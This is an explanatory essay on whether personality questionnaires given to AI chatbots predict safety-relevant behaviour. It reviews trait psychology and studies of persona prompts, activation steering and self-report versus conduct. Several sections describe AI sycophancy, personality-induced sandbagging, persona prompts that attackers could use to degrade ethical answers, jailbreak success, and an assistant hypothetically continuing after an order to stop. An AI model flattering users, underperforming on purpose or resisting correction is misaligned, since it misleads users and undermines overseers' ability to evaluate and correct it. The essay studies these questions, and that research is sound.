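# Does a human-style personality in AI systems matter for safety, and how should the claim be tested?

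## What the claim says

An AI assistant is a chat program built on a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. For some years researchers have given these assistants personality questionnaires written for people and published the results as personality profiles, which describe, for example, one model as more agreeable or more anxious than another. Some researchers also hold that the profile matters for safety because it predicts, or even partly determines, how an assistant treats its users, what it decides when it acts for them and which instructions it resists. The idea is important in practice because people now use such questionnaires to compare systems and to support claims about governance, as Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues observe in *Personality Without Persons?* (2026).

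An evaluator asks an assistant to rate sixty statements from 1 to 5, and its answers give it an agreeableness score of 4.6. She might infer that the assistant will be gentle with a distressed user. She might also infer that it will praise a hopeless business plan, or help with a request it should refuse, because refusing is disagreeable. Or she may have learned only that this model picks the friendlier answer on questionnaires.

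### Where trait scores come from

Psychologists derived the standard human personality traits from dictionary words. They assumed that people coin words for the differences between one another that matter to them, which is called the lexical hypothesis. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected 17,953 words that describe personality or behaviour from a dictionary of about 400,000, and classed 4,504 of them as names of traits in the strict sense. Warren Norman later cut a larger list to 2,797 terms. Researchers asked people to rate themselves or others on adjectives of this kind, then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. Someone rated as "kind" is usually also rated as "sympathetic" and "cooperative", and researchers treat what these ratings share as a single trait.

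This work produced five broad traits, which psychologists call the Big Five. Openness covers curiosity and a taste for new ideas, conscientiousness covers diligence and self-control, extraversion covers energy and sociability, and agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation. Neuroticism is proneness to negative emotion; many questionnaires report its opposite, emotional stability. Modern questionnaires mostly use short statements instead of single adjectives. The Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2), which is used in several studies of AI, has sixty statements, twelve for each trait. The scorer reverses the ratings on statements that describe the opposite of the trait, then averages all twelve ratings to get a score such as the 4.6. That score doesn't mean much until one knows what others score, because factor analysis derives traits from differences between members of a population.

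In 2004, Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee published HEXACO, a six-factor alternative based on lexical studies in several European and Asian languages. It keeps recognisable versions of the five traits and adds honesty-humility, which *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) summarises as covering sincerity, fairness, modesty and greed. People who score low on it flatter others to get what they want and break rules for personal gain. HEXACO is attractive for AI safety because it gives sincerity its own scale. The Big Five places honesty partly under agreeableness, next to warmth and sympathy, so an assistant that soothes everybody and one that tells people the truth could get the same score. It is unclear whether sincerity and agreeableness are as distinct in language models as they are in people.

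### How strongly traits predict what people do

Psychologists usually express the link between a trait and a behaviour as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the two have no linear relation and 1 when the relation is perfectly linear and positive. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that correlations between personality measures and behaviour rarely exceeded 0.30 to 0.40, and that the idea of broad traits was therefore untenable. In the long dispute that followed, defenders of traits replied that situations correlate with behaviour no more strongly than traits do. David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of well-known experiments, including Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, into correlations and got values of around 0.40. Seymour Epstein found that behaviour averaged over many occasions is much more consistent than any single act.

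In *The Power of Personality*, Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues (2007) replied by comparing traits with socioeconomic status and cognitive ability as predictors of mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. They included only prospective longitudinal studies, which measure the trait first and then follow people over time. They concluded that traits do matter for such important outcomes.

The individual correlations are nonetheless often small. In the averages that *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes* reproduces, educational attainment correlates at 0.148 with openness, 0.074 with conscientiousness and 0.008 with agreeableness; all five traits together reach 0.232. *Who Does Well in Life?* gives correlations between 0.04 and 0.20 in size for traits with income and wealth, compared with 0.34 and 0.40 for cognitive ability. The same traits correlate at 0.46 to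 0.63 with positive feelings. These higher correlations may partly reflect how feelings are measured. Like traits, feelings are measured largely by asking people questions, and people's answers tend to correlate more strongly with each other than with financial outcomes.

At *r* = 0.20, a trait score alone predicts one person's behavior only slightly better than chance. Suppose a researcher ranks 200 people by agreeableness, ranks them again by how often they help a stranger, and splits each ranking in half. With no correlation, about 50 of the 100 more agreeable people would be in the more helpful half. With a correlation of 0.20 and bell-shaped scores, about 56 would. At Mischel's upper figure of 0.40, about 63 would.

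An effect of this size still matters, though. *Benchmarks*, an online guide to effect sizes, puts typical effects in applied psychology between 0.20 and 0.30. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, criticise as misleading the common practice of squaring the correlation, which here would mean saying that the trait "explains" only 4 per cent of the variation. They argue that even a reliable *r* of 0.05, very small for explaining a single event, can have consequences before very long as its effects add up. In an assistant that holds a great many conversations a day, they would add up quickly. Human data cannot establish that a comparable link exists in AI systems, but if one does, it could help an evaluator predict the overall rate of flattery, though it would be almost no help in predicting one dangerous conversation.

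### Four things that people call an AI's personality

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from using one word for four different objects.

Questionnaire answers are the easiest to collect. Science News' *Are AI chatbot ‘personalities’ in the eye of the beholder?* describes an item in which an anxious friend asks the respondent to hold their hands. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to hold hands and offer support. Anthropic's Claude chose to listen and suggest breathing techniques, so it scored as less agreeable. Neither model can physically hold hands, so the item measures which sentence a model selects. A researcher quoted in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John’s College, Cambridge, warns that a chatbot can rate itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks under the same prompts.

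Users notice conversational style. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) likens Claude to an overly thoughtful colleague and calls Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, direct and contrarian. A chatbot's style need not match its questionnaire results. Ziang Xiao's team, whose work Science News also covers, built 500 chatbots with distinct personalities, checked those personalities with standard tests, and had 500 people each talk to one chatbot and rate it. The users' ratings often conflicted with the chatbots' own. Xiao thinks the users' impression is the one that matters. That is reasonable if the worry is how people come to trust a machine, but less so if it is what the machine does out of their sight.

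A prompted persona is a character that someone asks a model to adopt. Companies that deploy an assistant normally start the conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user often does not see. It may tell the model to be cheerful, blunt or a patient tutor. *Interpolative Decoding* cites work in which models take on arbitrary profiles from simple descriptions. Older open-source models seem to have been worse at this. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, a review from April 2026, lists a study of twelve of them that found limited adaptability. Even when a model's questionnaire scores change as requested, the way it talks in conversation may not. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that writing a Big Five trait into a prompt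 does not guarantee that the trait appears in what the model says. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch gave models identical personality prompts in an ice-breaking chat, a negotiation, a group decision and an empathy task, and got different language, behaviour and emotional tone in each.

The default character is what remains when nobody asks for anything else. It comes largely from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to continue text, in which developers train it further on example conversations and on judgements about which replies are better. Developers can aim this stage at a personality on purpose. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, assembled 100,000 dialogues that show how people express their traits in language and trained models on them, because they found that prompts which merely describe a trait suffer from problems of realism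 and validity. (Researchers can also change a persona by activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it runs.)

These distinctions affect what an experiment can show. If a researcher tells a model to be a ruthless negotiator and it negotiates ruthlessly, the result shows that a prompted persona can carry over into behaviour, or possibly just that the model follows instructions. It does not show how the model's default character negotiates, or whether a questionnaire would have revealed this.

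### The profiles that assistants give by default

Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff compared seven language models with 70 people. Their university, Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, reported the results in November 2026 in *Chatbots with personality?* The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 2, Microsoft's Orca 2 and Phi-3, and Meta's Llama-3. The researchers questioned each model ten times in German, using rating scales for self-esteem and the Big Five personality traits and open questions about interests, hopes for the future and behaviour under stress. The models described themselves as more conscientious, more agreeable and more emotionally stable than the people did. Their profiles were also fairly stable when the researchers repeated the questions, a day later according to Nautilus.

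Ten human raters and six chatbots then read the 140 written self-descriptions and judged the personality behind each. The human raters scored the models' texts higher than the human texts on every trait examined, with the largest difference on emotional stability, so the favourable picture appears in free writing as well as on the rating scales. Humans and chatbots were equally poor at detecting narcissism, according to Nautilus. That is a problem for safety evaluators because narcissism is closely related to low honesty-humility.

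The Mainz results are good evidence only about how models describe themselves, since even the raters were reading what the models had written about themselves. The seventy texts also came from just seven models, so they don't represent seventy individuals. Nor are the models the newest, with ChatGPT-3.5 dating from 2022 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025. The general pattern does recur elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave the BFI-2 to five chatbots, thirty times in each language, and got stable, favourable self-descriptions with very little negative emotion, as Digital Trends reports in *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages*. No model fully matched the human survey data from the country it was compared with.

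### Differences between models and within one model

Between-model variation is the difference between one model's profile and another's, such as ChatGPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3's. Within-model variation is the difference among one model's answers when the prompt wording, random seed, or sampling temperature changes. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. A claim that one assistant is more agreeable than another is justified only if the difference between them is large compared with the variation within each.

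In the Chinese study, for example, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 in English on open-mindedness, the BFI-2's name for openness, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.83. In Mandarin both scored 4.81. An evaluator who tested only in English would report a small difference between the models that disappears in Mandarin. Digital Trends adds that the researchers could not separate the effect of language from that of training data, model design or how the translated statements were understood.

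Models do, however, differ from one another on questionnaires. The April 2026 review calls reproducible, model-specific answers the most robust finding in its field, and cites a comparison in which ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Advanced and Grok had significantly different profiles. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave the BFI-2 to six models and found significant differences on four of the five traits. Scores also shifted within a model when they changed the temperature. It is less clear whether profiles are stable over time. *Personality testing of large language models* (2024) reports "limited temporal stability" in its full title, while the Mainz team found fairly stable profiles. The two studies used different models, which may be the whole explanation.

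It is hard to infer behaviour from the personality profiles in these data, for two reasons. First, many scores are near the top of the scale, and if every assistant rates itself as open-minded and dependable, those ratings do little to distinguish safe assistants from unsafe ones. Second, there are few models. If a trait and a behaviour had a correlation of 0.20 across seven models, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.65 to 0.83. Running each model a thousand times would give a better estimate for that model, but the sample would still contain only seven models.

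### Four claims inside one

The statement that an AI's personality matters for safety bundles together at least four claims, which need different evidence.

The *measurement claim* is that a model has a stable profile that a questionnaire can measure. Stable answers are necessary for this but probably not sufficient. In *Personality Without Persons?* Zierahn and colleagues ask whether Big Five questionnaires describe models appropriately, whether they capture differences between models, and whether the answers reflect internal factors like those in people. The same team's *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026) compares test answers with six defining characteristics of personality and concludes that models do not fully meet any of them.

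The *prediction claim* is that the profile predicts safety-relevant behaviour. The *causal claim* is that changing the trait changes the behaviour. The *usefulness claim* is that an evaluator learns something from the profile that she could not learn by testing the behaviour directly.

The assistant that scored 4.6 shows how each can hold while the next fails. Suppose it gets the same agreeableness score every time, in every wording and language. The evaluator then tests a hundred assistants for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. The evaluator counts how often each assistant endorses a user's mistake and finds no relation between that count and the agreeableness score. Measurement has succeeded, at least in the sense that the score is stable, but prediction has failed. This outcome is plausible, since *The Personality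 Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that self-reports and behaviour diverge in language models.

Suppose instead that the high scorers do flatter more. Some developers might reward replies that users like, which produces both friendly questionnaire answers and flattery. One developer then trains its assistant until its agreeableness score drops to 3.5 but leaves the reward in place, and the assistant flatters as much as before. In this case, the score predicted flattery well even though the trait did not cause it. A correlation across assistants cannot rule this out, because it compares different products, while the causal claim is about what happens when somebody changes one of them.

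Now suppose that lowering agreeableness does reduce flattery. Suppose also that the evaluator has already counted how often the assistant endorses users' mistakes in a thousand realistic conversations, and that adding the agreeableness score does not improve her forecast of what the assistant will do in public use. Then she does not need the questionnaire. For the usefulness claim to hold, the profile would have to help predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet, or that is too rare or dangerous to test.

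The claims do not always depend on the ones before them. A trained character could well cause behaviour even if no human questionnaire measures that character properly, in which case the causal claim would be true and the measurement claim false.

### The behaviour at issue

Three kinds of behaviour matter here. The first is how an assistant treats its users, whether it looks after their interests or flatters, manipulates or misinforms them. The second is how it makes decisions, in particular how much risk it takes and whether it cooperates with others or exploits them when it acts for somebody. The third is resistance to instructions, a phrase that covers two opposite things.

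An AI assistant should resist a user who asks for help breaking into a hospital's computers. Researchers often measure this resistance by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that a model answers harmfully (lower is better). But resistance is dangerous when the people responsible for an assistant tell it to stop a task, or try to retrain it because they have found a fault. An assistant that kept working after a legitimate order to stop could still have a very low attack success rate.

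One trait might push both kinds of resistance in the same direction. A very agreeable assistant could accept correction from its developers but also give in to the hospital attacker, while a stubborn one could refuse the attacker but also resist correction. If so, no level of the trait would be safe in both cases, and a study that reports a single figure for "resistance" or "compliance" would hide the trade-off. Developers need an assistant that distinguishes the attacker's instruction from their own, but the definition of agreeableness doesn't include whether a request is harmful or whether the person making it has the authority to do so.

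## The case that human traits shape safety

Researchers who think that traits bear on safety begin with what language models learn from, which is mostly text by and about people.

### The argument from human text

Human writing often describes a person's character and then shows how that person behaves. A novelist calls a clerk careless, and a few pages later the clerk loses a file. A language model learns by predicting how text continues, so after the word "careless" it assigns a higher probability to a lost file than it otherwise would. It learns roughly how much a trait description changes the probability of many kinds of conduct, from missed deadlines to broken promises, so changing the description changes the odds of all of them together.

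Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, base the argument on the lexical hypothesis, which also underlies the Big Five. They add a claim from human psychology that personality often predicts harmful or antisocial behaviour better than intelligence does. If the same holds for language models, safety evaluators who focus on a model's capabilities are neglecting the more useful variable.

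There is decent evidence that ordinary language carries information about people's traits and that models can extract it. Aidan Wright of the University of Michigan and his colleagues collected the words of more than 160 people, from short daily video diaries or longer recordings of their spontaneous thoughts. They had models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama answer personality questions as each person would. According to Rambler's *ИИ научился разбираться в людях лучше, чем друзья и близкие родственники*, a Russian news report on the study, the models' ratings came close to the people's own and also predicted their stress and social behaviour. This supports only the first step of the argument, since a model that can recognise carelessness in someone's diary is not necessarily careless itself.

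The argument requires only that a model have a pattern of traits that affects what it does, not a personality in any deeper sense. It is therefore compatible with the view of Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist quoted in Live Science's *AI can develop 'personality' spontaneously with minimal prompting, research shows*. He denies that models have personalities like those of humans, but describes a "patterned profile" that comes from training data and that people can easily modify.

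The argument also needs two further steps that are harder to grant. The first is that a model that has learned how writers portray careless clerks must also behave carelessly when a prompt calls the model careless. The second is that the same links between traits and behaviour must shape the model's default character, when no prompt mentions a trait. Models also learn from what writers believe about traits, which may be cruder than the truth. In people, a trait and an act often correlate at 0.2 or 0.3, whereas a careless clerk in a comic novel is careless on nearly every page. If models learn from the novel, traits could be more closely linked to behaviour in a model than in a person. That would help the argument, although the model would have learned a stereotype.

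### Measuring a profile and shaping it

Gregory Serapio-García, Mustafa Safdari and colleagues developed the method that Fitz and colleagues later used. They circulated it in 2023 as *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* and published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), the team, led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind, applied the method to 18 models.

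To measure a profile, the researchers use the IPIP-NEO, a public-domain questionnaire with 300 statements, 60 for each Big Five trait. They give the model one statement per prompt, such as "I get chores done right away", and ask for a rating from 1 to 5.

To shape a profile, the researchers put a description before each statement. The descriptions use adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg identified as markers of the five traits. They extended his list to 104 pairs of opposites, such as "thrifty" and "extravagant", which mark high and low conscientiousness. A qualifier before each adjective sets the level of the trait, and "extremely" is the strongest.

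A questionnaire is reliable if it measures consistently, and one common check is whether a respondent gives similar ratings to statements about the same trait. In people, the IPIP-NEO personality questionnaire scores between 0.70 and 0.90 on this internal consistency, where 1 is perfect. A questionnaire is valid if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure, which researchers can check by comparing it with an established test. In people, the IPIP-NEO correlates at about 0.85 with the commercial questionnaire it was modelled on. Fitz and colleagues credit Serapio-García's team with establishing both reliability and validity for language models, and with showing that the scores can be controlled. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) also reports that the method tests personality reliably and shapes it precisely. In its own 2023 summary,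 the team makes a slightly narrower claim, that the measurements are reliable and valid for some models under specific prompts, with stronger evidence for larger models and those tuned to follow instructions.

This is good support for the measurement claim for prompted personas, but much weaker evidence about conduct. If a model is told that it is extremely organised and then agrees that it gets its chores done, this shows that it can interpret "organised" and stay in character for one answer. St John's College, Cambridge says the traits that chatbots adopt make them more persuasive, but a questionnaire score cannot establish that. Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work mostly used survey-style tasks and left open whether a shaped profile changes behaviour elsewhere.

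Some of the change carries over into conversation. When Nagao and colleagues specified a trait in the prompt, that trait generally became more visible in the model's English dialogues, most clearly for openness and neuroticism. The effect was weaker for conscientiousness and agreeableness, the two traits that matter most in the safety experiments below. This may be because assistants are already so conscientious and agreeable by default that a prompt can add little.

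### An early study with personality types

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) called *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* the first comprehensive study of personality and safety in language models. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. This test assigns people one of sixteen four-letter types, based on extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Its makers took the types from Carl Jung's theory rather than from the statistical study of trait words, and it has no scale for neuroticism. It also splits every dimension at the midpoint, so a few changed answers can produce a different type. Someone who chooses the extravert answer 51 per cent of the time gets the same letter as someone who chooses it 95 per cent, and the opposite letter from someone who chooses it 49 per cent.

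The researchers used two small models, the Chinese model Baichuan and Meta's English-language Llama 2. Another group had already trained sixteen variants of each, one for every personality type. The variants performed about equally well on tests of general ability but differed on toxicity, privacy and fairness. But several of the links with personality changed direction between the two models. Variants with more of the feeling trait did worse on privacy and fairness if they were based on Baichuan and better if they were based on Llama 2. The paper discusses cultural differences between the languages, but an evaluator could hardly use a trait to predict privacy when the direction of the link depends on the model.

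The measurement also had problems. The team changed the order of the answer options and measured how well each model's answers agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across eleven models and several question formats, the values ran from −0.04 to 0.49. The team therefore averaged thirty runs for each model, which makes a score more stable but does not ensure that it is correct. A variant trained as an INFJ, an introverted type, still chose the extravert answer 63 per cent of the time. The team counted a model as having a trait if it chose the answer for that trait more than half the time. By that rule, none of the three variants in one of the paper's tables had the type it was trained to have.

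The researchers also tried to change a model's personality type directly, by activation steering. They ran sentences typical of each side of a dimension through the model and averaged its internal activity at one layer for each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, **v**. While the model writes, they replace the activity **h** at that layer with **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength of the change. Moving one variant from ISTJ to ISTP improved its privacy score by about 43 per cent and its fairness score by about 10 per cent, relative to their starting values. Toxicity got worse in this case and in the two others they tried.

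Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, also worked more often on extraverted, intuitive and feeling variants. Yet when the team compared eleven base models with their alignment-trained versions, eight of the aligned versions were more extraverted. If extraversion itself made models easier to jailbreak, one would expect alignment training to lower it, unless the training also strengthened the models' defences in some other way. Zhang and colleagues note that psychologists find a complex correlation between personality and safety, not causation.

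### Making models careless or hostile

Fitz and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Serapio-García study, make the fullest case. They took the adjective descriptions from the questionnaire and placed them before safety tests.

Their low-conscientiousness prompt asks the model to respond in a way that matches ten adjectives, each preceded by "extremely", including irresponsible, lazy, undisciplined, negligent and careless. The researchers wrote a low, a medium and a high prompt for each of the five traits, plus three that combined traits. The medium prompts describe the model as neither high nor low in the trait. They used these as system prompts for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three of Meta's models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-4-Maverick. All five are now well behind the leading systems. The prompts changed the questionnaire scores. GPT-4.1 normally scored 4.05 for conscientiousness,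 but it scored 1.10 with the low prompt and 5.00 with the high one.

The researchers used five tests, all built on multiple-choice questions:

- MMLU covers general knowledge and serves as the measure of capability.
- TruthfulQA asks about matters on which many people hold false beliefs.
- ETHICS has separate parts for commonsense morality, duties, justice, utilitarianism and virtue.
- WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
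- The sycophancy test asks a factual question, disputes the model's answer and counts how often the model changes it.

Fitz and colleagues call the effect of low conscientiousness "catastrophic" and write that three models lost 20 to 40 percentage points on safety tasks, but their detailed results are more uneven. GPT-4.1 lost between 26 and 39 points on TruthfulQA and every part of ETHICS. Llama-3-70B lost more than 20 points on TruthfulQA, commonsense morality and virtue, but only 5 on utilitarianism. None of the other three models lost more than 12.2 points on any of these tests.

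In the other main result, a hostile profile of low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism cut GPT-4.1's commonsense morality score by 26.4 points and Llama-3-70B's by 22.0, while general knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points in both. The researchers chose this profile to resemble the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which psychologists associate with manipulative and callous behaviour. The table gives the change from each model's normal score, in percentage points.

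| Model | Low conscientiousness: TruthfulQA | Low conscientiousness: commonsense morality | Low conscientiousness: MMLU | Hostile profile: TruthfulQA | Hostile profile: commonsense morality | Hostile profile: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −38.8 | −32.7 | −16.8 | −2.3 | −26.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | −28.2 | −21.8 | −8.0 | −8.2 | −22.0 | −2.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | −12.2 | −4.8 | −2.7 | −9.5 | −12.6 | −1.9 |
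| Llama-3-8B | +1.0 | −11.7 | −4.6 | −4.3 | −12.6 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.2 | −4.5 | −1.1 | −0.3 | −8.7 | −1.6 |

Fitz and colleagues draw two conclusions from the hostile profile. The first is that an attacker could use a persona to damage a model's ethical behaviour without making the model less competent, so evaluators should repeat their safety tests under hostile personas. The second concerns critics' argument that many safety tests only track capability, which lets developers present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice the critics call safetywashing. If a persona changes an ethics score but leaves general knowledge almost unchanged, the ethics score must reflect something besides capability. That inference seems sound, but it would hold equally well if the score reflected the model's willingness to play a part.

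### A trait or an instruction?

The obvious objection is that a model that answers carelessly after being told to be careless and negligent has done what it was told. The adjectives strengthen this objection, because the low-agreeableness list includes "immoral" and "dishonest", and the low-openness list includes "unintelligent" and "unanalytical". Low agreeableness alone cut the commonsense morality score by 20 to 32 points in all five models, more in every case than the hostile profile did. This is the most consistent large effect in the study, but it is also what one would expect if a model told it is extremely immoral gives immoral answers to moral questions.

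Some of GPT-4.1's scores look like role-play. The commonsense questions ask whether an action is wrong, so guessing would get about half of them right, and carelessness alone should move a score towards half. GPT-4.1 got 38.7 per cent under the low-conscientiousness prompt, so it either picked wrong answers more often than chance would or often failed to give an answer the scorer could count. Both are ways of playing someone lazy and irresponsible. In the sycophancy test, the same prompt, whose first adjective is "unsure", raised the share of answers the model changed from 9.5 to 98.8 per cent.

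The losses under low conscientiousness also don't isolate an effect on safety, because a model that gets more questions of every kind wrong will get more ethics questions wrong too. GPT-4.1's general knowledge score fell by 16.8 points in that condition, and Fitz and colleagues call this case the exception to their claim that safety and capability moved separately.

A high score on WMDP means that a model knows more that could help somebody build a weapon or attack a computer system. Fitz and colleagues nevertheless list it among the tests on which low conscientiousness produced drops in "safety-relevant metrics". GPT-4.1's chemistry score fell from 73.3 to 54.1 per cent, but this probably makes the model neither safer nor less safe, because the knowledge is still there and returns when someone removes the low-conscientiousness prompt. They also recognise a related danger, personality-induced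 sandbagging, in which a model underperforms because of its persona and an evaluator underestimates what it can do.

Another comparison in the study is even stronger evidence against the trait explanation. Besides the hostile profile in the table, the researchers tested one that combines low agreeableness and low conscientiousness with high extraversion. GPT-4.1 scored 1.17 for conscientiousness under this prompt, almost the same as the 1.10 it scored under the low-conscientiousness prompt alone. But its TruthfulQA score was 74.2 per cent under the combined prompt and 44.4 per cent under the low-conscientiousness prompt. If the level of conscientiousness caused the collapse in accuracy, these two scores should be similar. Llama-3-70B shows the same pattern, with a gap of nineteen points. Perhaps a prompt that consists only of words for carelessness and incompetence works as a request to do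 badly, whereas a longer description of a nasty but lively character does not.

The medium prompts show the opposite mismatch between scores and conduct. When the researchers described GPT-4.1 as neither organised nor disorganised, it scored exactly 3.00 on conscientiousness and on the seven other traits they measured, which the prompt had not mentioned. Its psychopathy score rose from 1.33 to 3.00, while its results improved by 5.2 points on TruthfulQA and fell by 3.7 on commonsense morality. Most likely, the model had started answering "3" by default, and an evaluator who relied on the psychopathy score would have raised a false alarm.

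Fitz and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They used a single style of prompt and warn that small changes in wording can cause large swings that don't transfer consistently between model families. They mostly varied one trait at a time, and they did not fully separate the effects of personality and capability. They also doubt that the human Big Five are the right dimensions for language models. In an additional check, they changed the prompt's tone, adjective order and closing words, as well as the sampling temperature. High-conscientiousness prompts still scored higher than low-conscientiousness ones by an average of 13.5 points on TruthfulQA and 14.3 on commonsense morality, compared with 4.0 on MMLU. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an accident of wording, but the obedience objection remains, because a model can obey an instruction to be careless however it is worded.

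The paper also contains errors that are a reason for some caution. Its appendix prints the same questionnaire scores for Llama-4-Maverick as for Llama-3-70B, although a separate calculation uses different figures. The paper's conclusion that the findings "put all reported results of safety benchmarks into question" is much broader than its evidence, which comes from five models answering multiple-choice questions.

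### The best reply

Fitz and colleagues can accept that the models were following the prompt. In their account, taken from a theory of how people's traits respond to situations, the prompt is the situation that activates a trait already latent in the model, so following the prompt would be how traits work here. The distinction may not matter much to someone who runs a public chatbot, since a persona that makes the assistant give bad moral answers is a hazard whatever the explanation. This is a fair defence of the causal claim for prompted personas. But an instruction to answer moral questions wrongly would do the same damage, and nobody would credit that to personality. The trait explains something extra only if it changes behaviour not specified in the prompt, or if it affects behaviour without being put into words at all.

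There is some evidence that a model's personality profile can change without a trait instruction in the prompt. Steering experiments by Zhang and colleagues changed both questionnaire answers and safety scores without one. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) offers a way to do this for the Big Five. It uses descriptions of 406 fictional characters, each with trait scores, to look for directions inside a model that correspond to the traits. Training can also change a profile. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), models trained towards feeling or thinking kept the new preference on questionnaires without any personality prompt. Their general abilities barely changed, with 22 of 24 accuracy scores moving by less than 1.2 percentage points. The title of *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) suggests that others hope to use such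 training to improve safety.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model called Combined Unsafe with and without an invented word in its system prompt. Without the word, the model scored low on all three dark-triad traits. With it, all three rose to near the top of the scale, agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, and extraversion and neuroticism rose. The word means nothing outside the model's training, so the model cannot have been following a dictionary definition. The result fits the idea that models store a whole cluster of human traits together, and most of the cluster resembles the one that psychologists find in people with dark-triad traits. However, the scores come from multiple-choice answers about personality, and the model may only have learned to describe a character with these traits.

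The most useful evidence for this view is probably a smaller result from Fitz and colleagues on extraversion. Their high-extraversion prompt uses words such as friendly, talkative, bold, energetic and cheerful, none of which refers to truth or accuracy. Yet TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by between 3.1 and 9.4 points, and general knowledge fell by less in four of them (Llama-3-8B was the exception). Simply adding a description cannot explain the fall, because the medium-extraversion prompt raised the TruthfulQA score in every model. Fitz and colleagues connect the fall to research in which extraverted people were more willing to deceive. A simpler possibility is that bold and cheerful characters in human writing repeat popular myths more often, and TruthfulQA tests for such myths. Under either explanation, the trait would have brought an unrequested behaviour with it, as the argument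 from human text predicts. Ruling out a general effect of emphatic language would require a control prompt with equally vivid adjectives unrelated to extraversion.

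## The case that a profile is only self-description

If models learn from human writing how traits relate to conduct, and if this shapes their default character, then an assistant's questionnaire scores should help predict what it does when no prompt mentions a trait. Several teams have tested this, and the scores have mostly been poor predictors. Sceptics conclude that a profile is a model's description of an assistant and may have little to do with how the assistant behaves.

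### How words and conduct could come apart

A person rating how careful she is can remember whether she locked the door and paid her bills, but an assistant starting a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier ones. It gives the answer that its training makes likely, and post-training rewards answers that sound considerate and calm. A model trained this way will probably agree that it is considerate, since agreeing sounds considerate, but it may still give in when a user insists on a mistake. Training could also teach a model to describe its own habits accurately, so the argument needs evidence.

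Post-training seems to make a model's self-description more orderly. Han and colleagues compared six open models before and after post-training. The post-trained versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their scores on most traits varied less when the researchers repeated the questions. Scores for self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals, also correlated with Big Five scores much as they do in people. A psychologist who saw such an orderly profile in a person would take it as a sign that the questionnaire was working.

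### Trait scores against behaviour

Han and colleagues then checked whether the orderly profiles predicted anything. They used twelve post-trained models, from a very small Qwen2.5 to the largest Llama 3.1, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire, and did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- In the risk task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards win points and bad cards lose them.
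- In the implicit-bias task, it matches words such as "good" and "bad" with names typical of different social groups.
- In the honesty task, it answers factual questions, some of them about invented things, and states how confident it is. It then reviews each answer and states its confidence again.
- In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers count how often it changes its answer.

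The honesty task gives two scores, one for whether confidence matches accuracy and one for whether the two confidence ratings match each other. The researchers ran everything 27 times per model, once for each combination of three system prompts, three temperatures and three random seeds. For each pairing of a trait with a task, they used human research to set an expectation, for example that agreeable people conform more.

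About 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent, so some of the links are probably real, though repeated runs of one model can make such tests find significance too often. But only 52 per cent of the significant links had the same direction as in people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. An evaluator who used human research to predict the direction of these links, such as whether a higher agreeableness score goes with more flattery, would have been right about half the time.

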